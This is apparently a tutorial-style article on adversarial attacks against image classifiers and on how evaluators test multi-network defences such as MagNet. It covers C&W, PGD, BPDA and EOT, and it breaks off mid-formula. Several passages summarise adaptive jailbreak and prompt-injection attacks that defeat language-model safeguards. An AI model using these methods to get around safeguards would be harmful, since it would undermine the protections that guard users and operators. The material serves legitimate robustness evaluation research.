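# How attacks built for one neural network are used to test defences made of several

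## How adversarial attacks on a single network work

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The textbook case involves an image classifier, a neural network that takes in a picture's pixels, gives each class a score and returns the class with the highest score. In 2013, Biggio et al. and Szegedy et al. produced pairs of images that looked alike to a person but that a network classified differently. Researchers have since proposed many defences, some of which combine several networks, with one classifying the image and others detecting tampering, cleaning the image or voting. Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it, and the attacks they usually use were developed for a single network with one output.

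### Budgets and robust accuracy

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attack may change an image. It is meaningful only with a stated measure of change, and three measures are common. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ, the L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Much of this literature uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with a usual budget of ε = 8/255 under L∞. This means that no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8.

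None of these norms matches human perception very well. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 73.71% accuracy under attack, and a follow-up in which people also failed on many of the attacked images it got wrong. Some of the classifier's remaining errors are therefore probably on images that no longer clearly show what their labels say.

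A model's clean accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly with no attack, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a given attack within a given budget. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected both figures for 98 CIFAR-10 models trained to withstand the 8/255 budget. On average, their clean accuracy was 87.49% and their robust accuracy was 53.44%. The most robust model had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while the best undefended classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

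Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, since a better attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

### What the attacker knows

The figure also depends on how much the attacker knows about the defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods against three attackers:

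- In an oblivious attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples as if the defence were absent and then tries them on the defended system.
- A grey-box attacker knows the design of the defence but not all its parameters. The usual move is to train a substitute, attack that, and hope the result also fools the original. Researchers call this carry-over from one model to another transfer.
- A white-box attacker knows everything, parameters included, and can mount an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it is meant to defeat.

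A defence that works against an oblivious attack can still fail against one aimed directly at it. One of the ten methods, from Grosse and colleagues, retrains a classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that it caught 98.5% of the examples from an oblivious attack. When they attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change they needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

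Sources define "grey-box" differently. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, use it for an attacker who needs the model only while training a generator of adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses it for an attacker with anything between full knowledge and almost none, such as one who has the architecture but not the parameters. NIST's definition is much closer to Carlini and Wagner's middle case.

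### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the attack that now goes by their initials, C&W. It is a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen error. The attacker starts from an image x, picks a wrong class t as the target, and looks for a new image x′ that solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

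The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original input. The second is a penalty for not yet fooling the network, and most of the ingenuity is in its design.

Z(x′) denotes the logits, the raw class scores that the network's last step, the softmax, turns into probabilities that add up to one. Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. The inner maximum is the largest logit among the classes other than the target. Subtracting the target's logit from it gives a margin, which is positive while another class has a higher logit than the target and negative once the target's logit is the highest.

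For example, a network with the classes cat, dog and ship might give a photograph of a cat the logits 5, 2 and −1. The attacker wants the network to classify it as "dog". Cat has the highest logit among the other classes, so the margin is 5 − 2 = 3. If small pixel changes bring the logits to 3.0, 3.6 and −1, the margin becomes 3.0 − 3.6 = −0.6, and the network classifies the photograph as "dog".

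The next step depends on κ, the confidence margin. With κ = 0, the outer maximum compares −0.6 with 0 and returns 0. This is the penalty's minimum, so raising the "dog" logit further doesn't help, and the attack works only on shrinking the distance. With κ = 2, the outer maximum compares −0.6 with −2 and returns −0.6, so the penalty can keep falling until "dog" leads by 2, for example at logits of 2.5, 4.5 and −1. A higher κ requires more distortion, but the network misclassifies the resulting example more confidently, which also makes the example more likely to transfer.

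The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. Suppose the "dog" image lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from the photograph, and κ = 0. Its total is then 0.5, whatever c is. The untouched photograph has a distance of zero and a total of 3c. At c = 0.1 that is 0.3, which is lower than 0.5, so minimising the total favours the untouched photograph and the label stays the same. At c = 1 it is 3, so the "dog" image is favoured. If c is very large, the search moves quickly towards the new label and the distance has little influence. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 they always succeeded but with larger changes than necessary. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. Their comparison of loss functions used 20 such rounds per image, each with 10,000 steps of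 gradient descent.

The attack minimises its objective by gradient descent. The gradient lists, for every pixel, how fast the objective would rise if that pixel became a little brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass, and the attack then moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the objective. The formula uses logits because the softmax is almost flat near a clean image, so a penalty built on probabilities has a tiny gradient there and a large one near the class boundary. For one such penalty, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the start and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits both.

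### Defensive distillation

The attack first broke defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and colleagues had proposed a little earlier. The defender trains a network whose softmax divides the logits by a "temperature" T, then uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape at the same temperature. The defender then deploys the second network with T set back to 1. Earlier published attacks had succeeded about 95% of the time on ordinary networks but only 0.5% of the time on distilled ones.

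Carlini and Wagner explained why earlier attacks failed against defensive distillation. A network trained with its logits divided by a temperature of 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature is set back to 1, the softmax output is so close to one for the winning class and zero for the rest that its gradient rounds to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Attacks that follow this gradient then have no direction to move in. The C&W attack uses the logits instead of the softmax output, and it found an adversarial example for every image. On MNIST, with randomly chosen targets, the average L2 change was 2.2, against 1.76 without the defence. Raising the temperature had seemed to improve security, but it made no difference to that distance.

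Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They computed high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tested them on the distilled one. With the confidence parameter κ set to 40, all of the examples fooled the distilled network too.

### When the gradient is missing: PGD, BPDA and EOT

Distillation left the adversarial examples in place but made them harder to find using gradients. This is called gradient masking, where a defence has no useful gradients, so gradient-based attacks fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. It can happen by accident. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) gives the example of networks that store rounded numbers to save memory. The derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere.

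In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all described as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh in part.

The basic attack for a fixed L∞ budget was projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had made standard. C&W asks for the smallest change that causes an error. PGD fixes the budget and asks for the worst image inside it:

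xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) )

Here L is a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the true label y. The sign keeps only the direction for each pixel, α is the step size, and Π clips the result back into the budget. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that no other attack using gradients alone would do much better. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network on images produced by PGD, a method called adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, and this was one of only two whose claimed robustness they could not reduce. The network kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031 (8/255, rounded).

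PGD needs a gradient, though, and some components do not have one. For these Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, BPDA. Let g be a preprocessing step, such as JPEG compression, and f the classifier behind it. Since g is supposed to return more or less the image it received, they write

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker runs the real g forwards, computes the classifier's gradient at g's output, and uses that gradient as if it were the gradient at the original image. More generally, any differentiable function close to g can replace it on the backward pass. One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Its designers reported 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031 when they combined it with adversarial training. BPDA with a smooth approximation of the encoding cut that to 30%, well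 below what adversarial training achieves alone. The original evaluation already contained a warning sign, because examples transferred from a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, and an attacker who sees less of the defence should not do better than one who sees all of it.

BPDA replaces the real component with a stand-in only on the backward pass, which matters a good deal for defences with many parts. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on the forward pass too, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and did not work at all against another.

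Randomness needs a different repair. If the defence resizes the image at random or switches off random neurons, the gradient from one run describes a network that will not exist on the next run. Expectation over Transformation, EOT, averages over many draws:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ f(tⱼ(x))

where t is the random transformation and t₁ to tₙ are independent samples of it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, invented it for physical objects, where the random part is camera angle and lighting; their 3D-printed turtle came out as "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. Against defences the number of samples can be small. Stochastic activation pruning drops neurons at random, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Ten samples per step were enough for Athalye and colleagues to bring its accuracy to 0% at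 ε = 0.031.

Researchers still routinely use these methods. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its defence with PGD and C&W at 8/255, as well as the standard suite AutoAttack. *DRIFT* (2025) combines BPDA and EOT to check a randomised filter for masked gradients.

### What the attacks assume

The formulas above depend on four conditions that are mostly left implicit because a plain classifier easily meets them. Defences with several components tend to violate at least one of them.

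- There is one function from pixels to scores, and it is differentiable all the way through. Any stage that rounds, compresses or applies a hard-coded rule violates this. So, less obviously, can a purifier, a component that tries to remove the adversarial change before classification. If it runs a network many times in a loop, the gradient exists on paper but may shrink to nothing or blow up on the way back. BPDA is the usual repair.
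- There is one set of logits. An ensemble has a set for each member, and a majority vote counts answers and ignores the scores behind them. Somebody has to decide what Z(x′) means before the C&W formula can run at all.
- The same input always gives the same output. A purifier that adds random noise, or a defence that picks one of its networks at random for each input, violates this, and EOT is the repair to try.
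- Success depends on the label alone. A detector, a component that rejects inputs it judges to be adversarial, changes what the attacker has to achieve: an image that the classifier labels "dog" is still a failure if the detector throws it out. Nothing in the C&W penalty measures that, so the attacker needs a new loss that covers both networks.

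## Why attacks are borrowed, and what leaving a network out does to the result

When a defence does not meet one of these four conditions, its evaluator can design a new attack or adjust an old one. Many evaluators adjust an old one, and the quickest way is to leave out the component of the defence that stops the attack from running. This can make the reported robustness too high or too low, depending on whether the component is missing during the search for adversarial examples, during the check that they work, or during both.

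### Why evaluators reuse old attacks

When a design is new, nobody has yet built an attack for it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers have tuned and tested existing attacks only against existing defences, so an attack run with its default settings may well do badly against a new defence.

Most evaluators now try to attack their own designs. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of defences tested with an adaptive attack at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of each to well below the reported figure, although most of the papers had included an adaptive attack. Those papers often reused an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier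 defence, without considering what the new one required. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that attack papers are partly responsible, because they usually present the attack that finally worked and omit the earlier attempts and how it was found, so readers copy the attack without learning how to develop one.

Copying an attack is risky because, as Tramèr and colleagues state in an informal "no-free-lunch theorem", for any attack someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes such a case. Some defended classifiers have extra "dummy" classes. The C&W attack counts an image as a success once any wrong class has the highest score, and a dummy class is the easiest wrong class to reach. The attack stops there even though this does the defender no harm, so the defence looks more robust than it is.

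Reusing attacks also saves memory and computing time. To backpropagate through a chain of networks, a computer has to keep the intermediate values of every network until the backward pass reaches them. Two networks of equal size need roughly twice the memory of one, and a purifier that runs its network 100 times needs roughly 100 times as much, unless the evaluator recomputes the values, which takes longer. Even Tramèr and colleagues, testing a defence whose preprocessing took about a second per image, reused the best attack they had found on a variant that needed less computation.

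Programming can take longer than running the attack. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the nine defences they tested as attacking them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gathered 211 papers that proposed distinct image defences and came with code. After a few hours of work on each, they had running code for 46. Most failures came from outdated libraries and missing instructions. They also had language-model agents attack the defences, and one agent broke 75% of a set with simple code written for teaching but only 13% of those with the original research code. The code apparently caused much of the difficulty, though this obstacle has probably shrunk since early 2025 as coding agents have improved.

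Evaluations of language-model safeguards follow the same pattern. These safeguards are meant to stop jailbreaks, where a user tries to get forbidden content out of a model, and prompt injections, where someone hides instructions in material the model reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluators mostly replayed fixed lists of old attack prompts or ran a generic search with little computation. The researchers blame a lack of effective automated attacks and the amount of computation needed to run those that exist. One common search method makes 256,000 queries to optimise a string of 20 tokens. When they adapted their own attacks to twelve defences, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though the original evaluations of most of the defences had found near-zero success rates for attackers.

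Some recent evaluations still use attacks that were not adapted to the defence being tested. *STACK* (2025) tests pipelines of several safeguards but leaves adaptive attacks out of its baseline tests, on the grounds that they would need substantial modification. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) still calls adaptive evaluation of defences for web-browsing agents "limited in scope". It cites one earlier defence tested with a single fixed instruction aimed at the guard, and another tested with no tailored attack. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), some defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

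Reusing attacks also makes papers easier to compare. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), for instance, uses a common set of 15 attacks and runs the defences from their authors' code. But an attack can be better suited to one defence than another, and the results then reflect that fit as well as the defences' robustness. *RATION* (2026), which proposes an access-control system for AI agents, optimised attacks against that system and replayed them unchanged on its competitors. It warns that the competitors may be more vulnerable than the results suggest. *APEX* (2026) instead optimises each attack separately against every defence it compares. The attack texts then differ between defences, but the procedure stays the same, which seems the better thing to hold constant.

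It also helps to count the best attack on each image. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on the first five of ten images and another fools it on the other five. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them reduces accuracy to 0%. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. both recommend reporting this per-image figure.

Finally, authors have little to gain from breaking their own work. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, observes that someone who spends six months on a defence and then defeats it has nothing to publish. He doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. Strong attacks take time, few reviewers know enough to demand them, and each of the big conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers. Outsiders have little incentive either, because researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defence publishable. Attack papers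 therefore tend to break eight or ten at once. In 2019 there was about one paper re-testing old defences for every ten proposing new ones. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) adds that a surprising break is easier to present and evaluate than a claim to have withstood every attack tried, which a later attack can overturn.

### Four protocols

The full pipeline is the defence as deployed, with every network and decision rule in place. The reduced pipeline is the version an evaluator makes by removing or replacing a component so that an attack can run. Evaluators combine the two in four ways, depending on which pipeline they use to compute the attack and which they use to check it.

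| Protocol | Where the attack is computed | Where success is checked | Possible error in measured robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer testing | Reduced pipeline | Full pipeline | Too high |
| Reduced-only testing | Reduced pipeline | Reduced pipeline | Too high or too low |
| Approximate-gradient testing | Full pipeline, with stand-in gradients | Full pipeline | Too high |
| Component-wise testing | Each component separately | Each component separately, with the figures then combined | Too high or too low |

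Robust accuracy measured by transfer testing or approximate-gradient testing is an upper bound on the worst-case figure, as it is for a single network. Both methods end by running the altered image through the full pipeline, so every success they record is real, however crude the gradients were.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes the measured figure as a tractable surrogate for the true risk. A designer who improves the surrogate may only have made adversarial examples harder to find. The paper's gradient-free attacks reduced the accuracy of several defences to nearly zero.

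Randomised defences need extra care because a single wrong answer may be due to chance. Tramèr and colleagues found one that misclassified unaltered images 5–10% of the time. The evaluator should run each altered image repeatedly and report how often the attack succeeds.

Reduced-only testing has no such guarantee, because the evaluator never runs the full pipeline. The missing purifier might have repaired an image that fooled the classifier, or the missing detector might have rejected it, so the defence may be stronger than the test suggests. But the missing component may also have its own weaknesses. Many vision systems shrink an image before classifying it, and *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes attacks on this step that mislead the classifier without any access to it. An evaluator who starts from the scaled image cannot find these attacks.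 *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) concludes that testing an audio system end to end is more realistic than testing its model in isolation.

Testing components separately adds an assumption about how their failures combine. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 40% of images and the detector misses 10% of the attacked images. The attack defeats both on 4% of images if the two failures are independent, 10% if every image the detector misses also fools the classifier, and zero if none does. These figures hold only for that attack, and one designed against both components may succeed on more than 10%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) derives a formula for when combining language-model safeguards is worthwhile.

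Components can also interfere with each other when nobody is attacking. *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports a task in which an AI agent completed a required transaction when each of several defences was used alone. With all the defences switched on, the agent produced malformed output when it tried to choose a tool, a failure that testing the components separately would not have revealed.

### A worked example

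A defence with two input numbers is small enough to check by hand. The purifier keeps the first number and sets the second to zero:

g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0)

The classifier receives the purifier's output (u₁, u₂) and returns the sign of u₁ + 3u₂. The input (1, 0) gets a score of 1, so the answer is "plus". The attacker wants to turn the answer to "minus" with the smallest possible change to the input, measured by L2 distance.

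In the full pipeline the score is just x₁, because the purifier discards x₂. The smallest attack lowers x₁ from 1 to 0, where the score is about to change sign, so the true breaking distance is 1.

In reduced-only testing, the evaluator drops the purifier and attacks the sign of x₁ + 3x₂. The second number now has three times the influence of the first, and the nearest point on the boundary is (0.9, −0.3), since 0.9 − 3 × 0.3 = 0. That point is only √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.316 away, so the defence looks about three times weaker than it is. The purifier would have turned the point into (0.9, 0), which is still well on the "plus" side.

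Transfer testing starts with the same search but checks the result on the full pipeline, so (0.9, −0.3) counts as a failed attack. The attacker can raise the confidence margin κ and try again. Each new example lies further along the same line, with x₂ falling by 3 for every 1 that x₁ falls. The examples reach the full pipeline's decision boundary only at (0, −3), which requires κ = 9. That point is √(1² + 3²) = 3.16 from the original input, more than three times the true distance to the boundary.

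BPDA also gives 3.16 when it uses the identity in place of the purifier on the backward pass. It then follows the classifier's gradient, (1, 3), instead of the full pipeline's true gradient, (1, 0). The attack therefore puts nine tenths of its squared distance into the second coordinate, which the purifier discards.

With a fixed budget, these distances become errors in robust accuracy. At ε = 0.5 the input is robust, but reduced-only testing counts it as broken. At ε = 2 it is breakable, but transfer testing and identity BPDA count it as robust.

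The purifier returns the clean input (1, 0) unchanged, so it perfectly meets the usual condition for identity BPDA there, that the component's output should be close to its input. However, the gradients do not match, and comparing outputs on clean data cannot reveal this. The size of the error also depends on the norm. Under L∞, each number has its own allowance, so wasted movement in x₂ does not reduce the allowance for x₁. Identity BPDA that steps by the sign of the gradient reaches (0, −1) at an L∞ distance of 1, which is the true breaking distance under that norm.

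Reduced-only testing instead overstates the defence's strength if the preprocessor multiplies x₂ by 10 rather than deleting it. This version also leaves (1, 0) unchanged, but the full pipeline's score is now x₁ + 30x₂, and the true breaking distance is 1/√901, or 0.033. Without the preprocessor, the evaluator still measures 0.316, more than nine times the true distance. Transfer testing gives 0.035, which is only slightly too high.

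The same classifier shows how testing components separately can underrate a defence. Suppose a detector replaces the purifier and rejects any input whose x₂ is more than 0.1 from zero, and the attacker has a budget of 0.5. The attacker can fool the classifier alone at a distance of 0.316 and can evade the detector alone by leaving x₂ unchanged. The nearest point that defeats both is (0.3, −0.1), at a distance of 0.71, so the pair is secure within this budget, although multiplying the two success rates of 100% would suggest that it offers no protection.

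### How much transfer testing can miss

Transfer testing can greatly overstate the robustness of real networks. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. They make an exception for cases where the evaluator can turn the defended model into a nearly identical one that is easier to attack.

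The choice of source model matters too. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks across 181 image classifiers. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, examples computed on other defended models reduced accuracy by at least 4.61 percentage points more, on average, than examples computed on undefended ones. Testing with undefended sources alone could understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73. These attacks transferred between separately trained networks. Transfer may well be easier when the attack is computed on a defence with its purifier removed, because the classifier's parameters stay the same.

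A difference in preprocessing alone can make attacks transfer less well. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a target with the same architecture as the attacker's model but different rules for which bytes of a file it reads. Transferred attacks succeeded significantly less often. An attacker who searched over the possible rules needed less computation than one who did not, but more than if the preprocessing had matched.

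DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, applied transfer testing to every defence it covered. It computed adversarial examples on undefended models and tested them on defended ones, but the results were presented as white-box. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) objects that these results apply only to an attacker who never sees or queries the defended model. He grants that whether attacks transfer may be interesting, but says it is not what DEEPSEC was presented as measuring.

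DEEPSEC also replayed only the examples that had fooled the undefended model, which distorted its comparison of attacks. Against an adversarially trained network, a single-step attack appeared to succeed 39% of the time and its stronger, multi-step version only 16.3%. But DEEPSEC had replayed just 134 examples from the single-step attack and all 1,000 from the multi-step version, so the first fooled the network about 52 times and the second about 163 times.

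Despite these weaknesses, Carlini and colleagues recommend a transfer test as one check among several. They suggest the undefended baseline as a good first source of attacks if the defence only adds layers to it. A transfer test gets around masked gradients, as it did with defensive distillation, and can reveal a faulty white-box attack, as it did with thermometer encoding.

### Attack the whole defence or its weakest part

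Tramèr and colleagues draw a few general themes from their thirteen attacks, above all that an attack should be as simple as possible. Two of the other themes seem to conflict. One is to attack the full defence, or a function close to it, including preprocessing wherever possible. The other is to identify the important parts of a complicated defence and target only those.

The advice to include everything applies to components that change the image before it reaches the classifier, like the purifier in the worked example. Leaving one out points the search in the wrong direction. One defence in the study compressed images with a Fourier-type transform, and its reported accuracy was over 75% against attacks computed without the transform. Once the attackers included the transform, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels to fool the classifier, about the same as for an undefended network.

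Attacking one component works better when several feed one decision and most of them barely affect it. Each extra term in the loss adds an objective for gradient descent to balance, and some of the budget may be used on objectives that don't matter. One classifier in the study combined four terms into each class score, but only one term varied much between classes, and attacking that term alone brought accuracy below 5%. Leaving a component out is safer still when it doesn't affect the decision at all. Another defence took the exponential of its scores and then the logarithm, which cancel out mathematically but made the gradients unstable.

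Both pieces of advice concern where the gradient comes from, and the evaluator has to check the result on the full pipeline either way. Targeting one part is therefore transfer testing with a carefully chosen reduced pipeline. A bad choice weakens the attack but can't produce a false success. If most of the examples stop working on the full pipeline, the missing component probably belongs in the gradient. Both pieces of advice can apply to the same defence, and Tramèr and colleagues list both for four of the thirteen they examine.

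Their other themes concern the loss and the search:

- The attacker should look for an objective that is easy to optimise. Aiming at each wrong class in turn is sometimes easier than asking for any error. Against detectors, it often works to imitate the network's internal response to a clean image of another class.
- The loss should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always makes for a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can return an image that fails.
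- If gradient descent struggles, a method that uses only the model's scores or final answers may do better.
- If the defence includes adversarial training, its designers should train on a strong attack adapted to the defence. Several combined defences in the study were less robust than adversarial training alone.

The consistency requirement also limits BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating BPDA as a general method for non-differentiable functions, and say that the loss must already be almost differentiable.

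### Removing a component to measure its contribution

An ablation also removes a component, but it does so to find out what the component contributes. Researchers are studying the reduced pipeline in this case, so it is correct to compute and check the attack on it. In the worked example, the classifier breaks at 0.316 without the purifier and at 1 with it, and the difference is the purifier's contribution. Reporting 0.316 is an error only if it is presented as the robustness of the whole defence.

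Ablation can show that a defence works for a different reason than its design suggests. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the classifier from one purifying defence without the purifier and could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had not been trained on adversarial examples. Some of the defence's robustness evidently came from training the classifier on purified images.

Each version in an ablation needs its own attack. In *DefenseComposer*, an automated search found text that got past one stack of defences in 1 of 10 tasks, and the same text succeeded in none of the 10 with the defences removed. The search had fitted the text to the context that the stack creates, and the agent could behave differently without those defences. The result is therefore weak evidence that the defences made the agent less secure, especially as it rests on a single success.

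Evaluators can also test the attack by removing parts of the defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing every component intended for security while keeping the changes made for other reasons. If the attack still fails, something unrelated to security is probably blocking it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* describes a stricter check, which slightly modifies the network so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example, and a sound attack must succeed. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original evaluation failed this check, while stronger attacks that break those defences passed it.

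The result of an ablation can also depend on what replaces the removed part. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how many of the refusals credited to a language-model guardrail are actually caused by it. With the same attack, prompts, defence and judge, the guardrail's measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four test settings or in none, depending only on the text placed in one internal slot. A stronger attack would not have exposed the problem, so an evaluator needs to report both what was removed and what replaced it.

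## MagNet, a classifier surrounded by autoencoders

MagNet, a defence for image classifiers, violates two of the four conditions that standard attacks rely on, because its detectors can reject an image that fools the classifier and it can pick one of its networks at random. Meng and Chen (2017) removed the detectors from their own defence so that the C&W attack would run, and explained why in *MagNet*. A later attack, run with the detectors in place, got nearly the opposite result, which shows how removing networks for a test can change the reported figure.

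### How MagNet works

MagNet surrounds an ordinary classifier with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. Meng and Chen trained the autoencoders only on clean images, so the autoencoders should copy clean images accurately and unusual ones less so. Because the training used no adversarial examples, Meng and Chen expected the defence to work against attacks they had not anticipated.

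An image x goes to the detectors first. A reconstruction detector runs it through an autoencoder AE, measures the error ‖x − AE(x)‖, and rejects the image if the error is above a threshold. The defender sets the threshold using a separate batch of clean images. On MNIST, Meng and Chen used two such detectors and let each reject at most 0.1% of clean images.

Some adversarial changes are too small to raise the reconstruction error much. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen therefore combined one reconstruction detector with two that run the classifier twice, on the image and on its reconstruction, and compare the class probabilities. If these are P and Q, and M is their average, the detector computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence

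JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier gives "ship" a probability of 0.90 on an image and 0.88 on its reconstruction. The divergence is about 0.0005. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.20, the divergence is about 0.28, and the detector can reject the image. When the classifier is almost certain of the same class both times, the divergence is close to zero and hides any smaller differences. The two detectors therefore divide the logits by temperatures of 10 and 40 before the softmax.

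An image that passes every detector goes to the reformer, which is an autoencoder, and the classifier labels the reformer's output instead of the original image. MagNet lowered clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

Meng and Chen also proposed training many autoencoders and choosing among them at random, for example for each session or image. To make the autoencoders differ, they added a term to the training loss that penalises similar outputs. Their experiment used eight reformers.

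### How its designers tested it

Meng and Chen computed most of their attacks on the classifier alone and then ran the altered images through MagNet. This is transfer testing with an oblivious attack. The table shows the results for C&W in three norms and for DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

| Attack | MNIST, bare classifier | MNIST, with MagNet | CIFAR-10, bare classifier | CIFAR-10, with MagNet |
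|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, L∞ | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| C&W, L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| C&W, L∞ | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| C&W, L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

These accuracies count an adversarial example as correct if MagNet rejects it or labels it correctly, which is how MagNet could score 100% against one single-step attack on CIFAR-10, well above its accuracy on clean images. A few of the other tests were very easy. On MNIST, the classifier without MagNet still had 96.8% accuracy against one attack with ε = 0.005.

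Meng and Chen also varied the C&W attack's confidence margin κ, from 0 to 40 on MNIST, where MagNet's accuracy stayed above 99%, and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10, where it stayed above 80%. The reformer repaired most images at low κ, and the detectors caught most of them at high κ. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dipped in between, in what Meng and Chen called a "window of opportunity for the attacker", because the reformer was already failing and the detectors were not yet catching much.

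The sweep covers many attack strengths, but every image was computed without the defence, so the accuracies may be too high, as in any transfer test.

To test the random choice of reformer, Meng and Chen included part of the defence in the attack. The published C&W attack models one network, and they wrote that it "cannot handle MagNet", which has at least two networks making separate decisions. So they removed the detectors and attacked the classifier together with one of the eight reformers. They kept κ at 0 because they thought it unfair to use high-confidence examples without the detectors meant to catch them.

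When MagNet used the same reformer as the attacker, accuracy fell to about zero. With any other reformer it was above 90%, and with one chosen at random it was about 81%. That 81% depends almost entirely on how often the attacker guesses the reformer correctly, since accuracy of zero one time in eight and about 92.5% otherwise averages to 81%. With a hundred reformers, the same attack would leave accuracy at nearly 92%, even if a better attack could fool them all at once.

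Removing the detectors made MagNet easier to fool in this test, because nothing could reject an image. But it also led Meng and Chen to use the lowest confidence setting, which weakened the attack because examples made at that setting are the least likely to transfer from one reformer to another. The low setting probably mattered more, together with the decision to attack only one reformer at a time.

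### An attack through locally trained copies

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, kept the detectors and gave them a term of their own in the loss. They trained 32 autoencoders to serve as local detectors and reformers, separate from the 16 used by the defender, and solved

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

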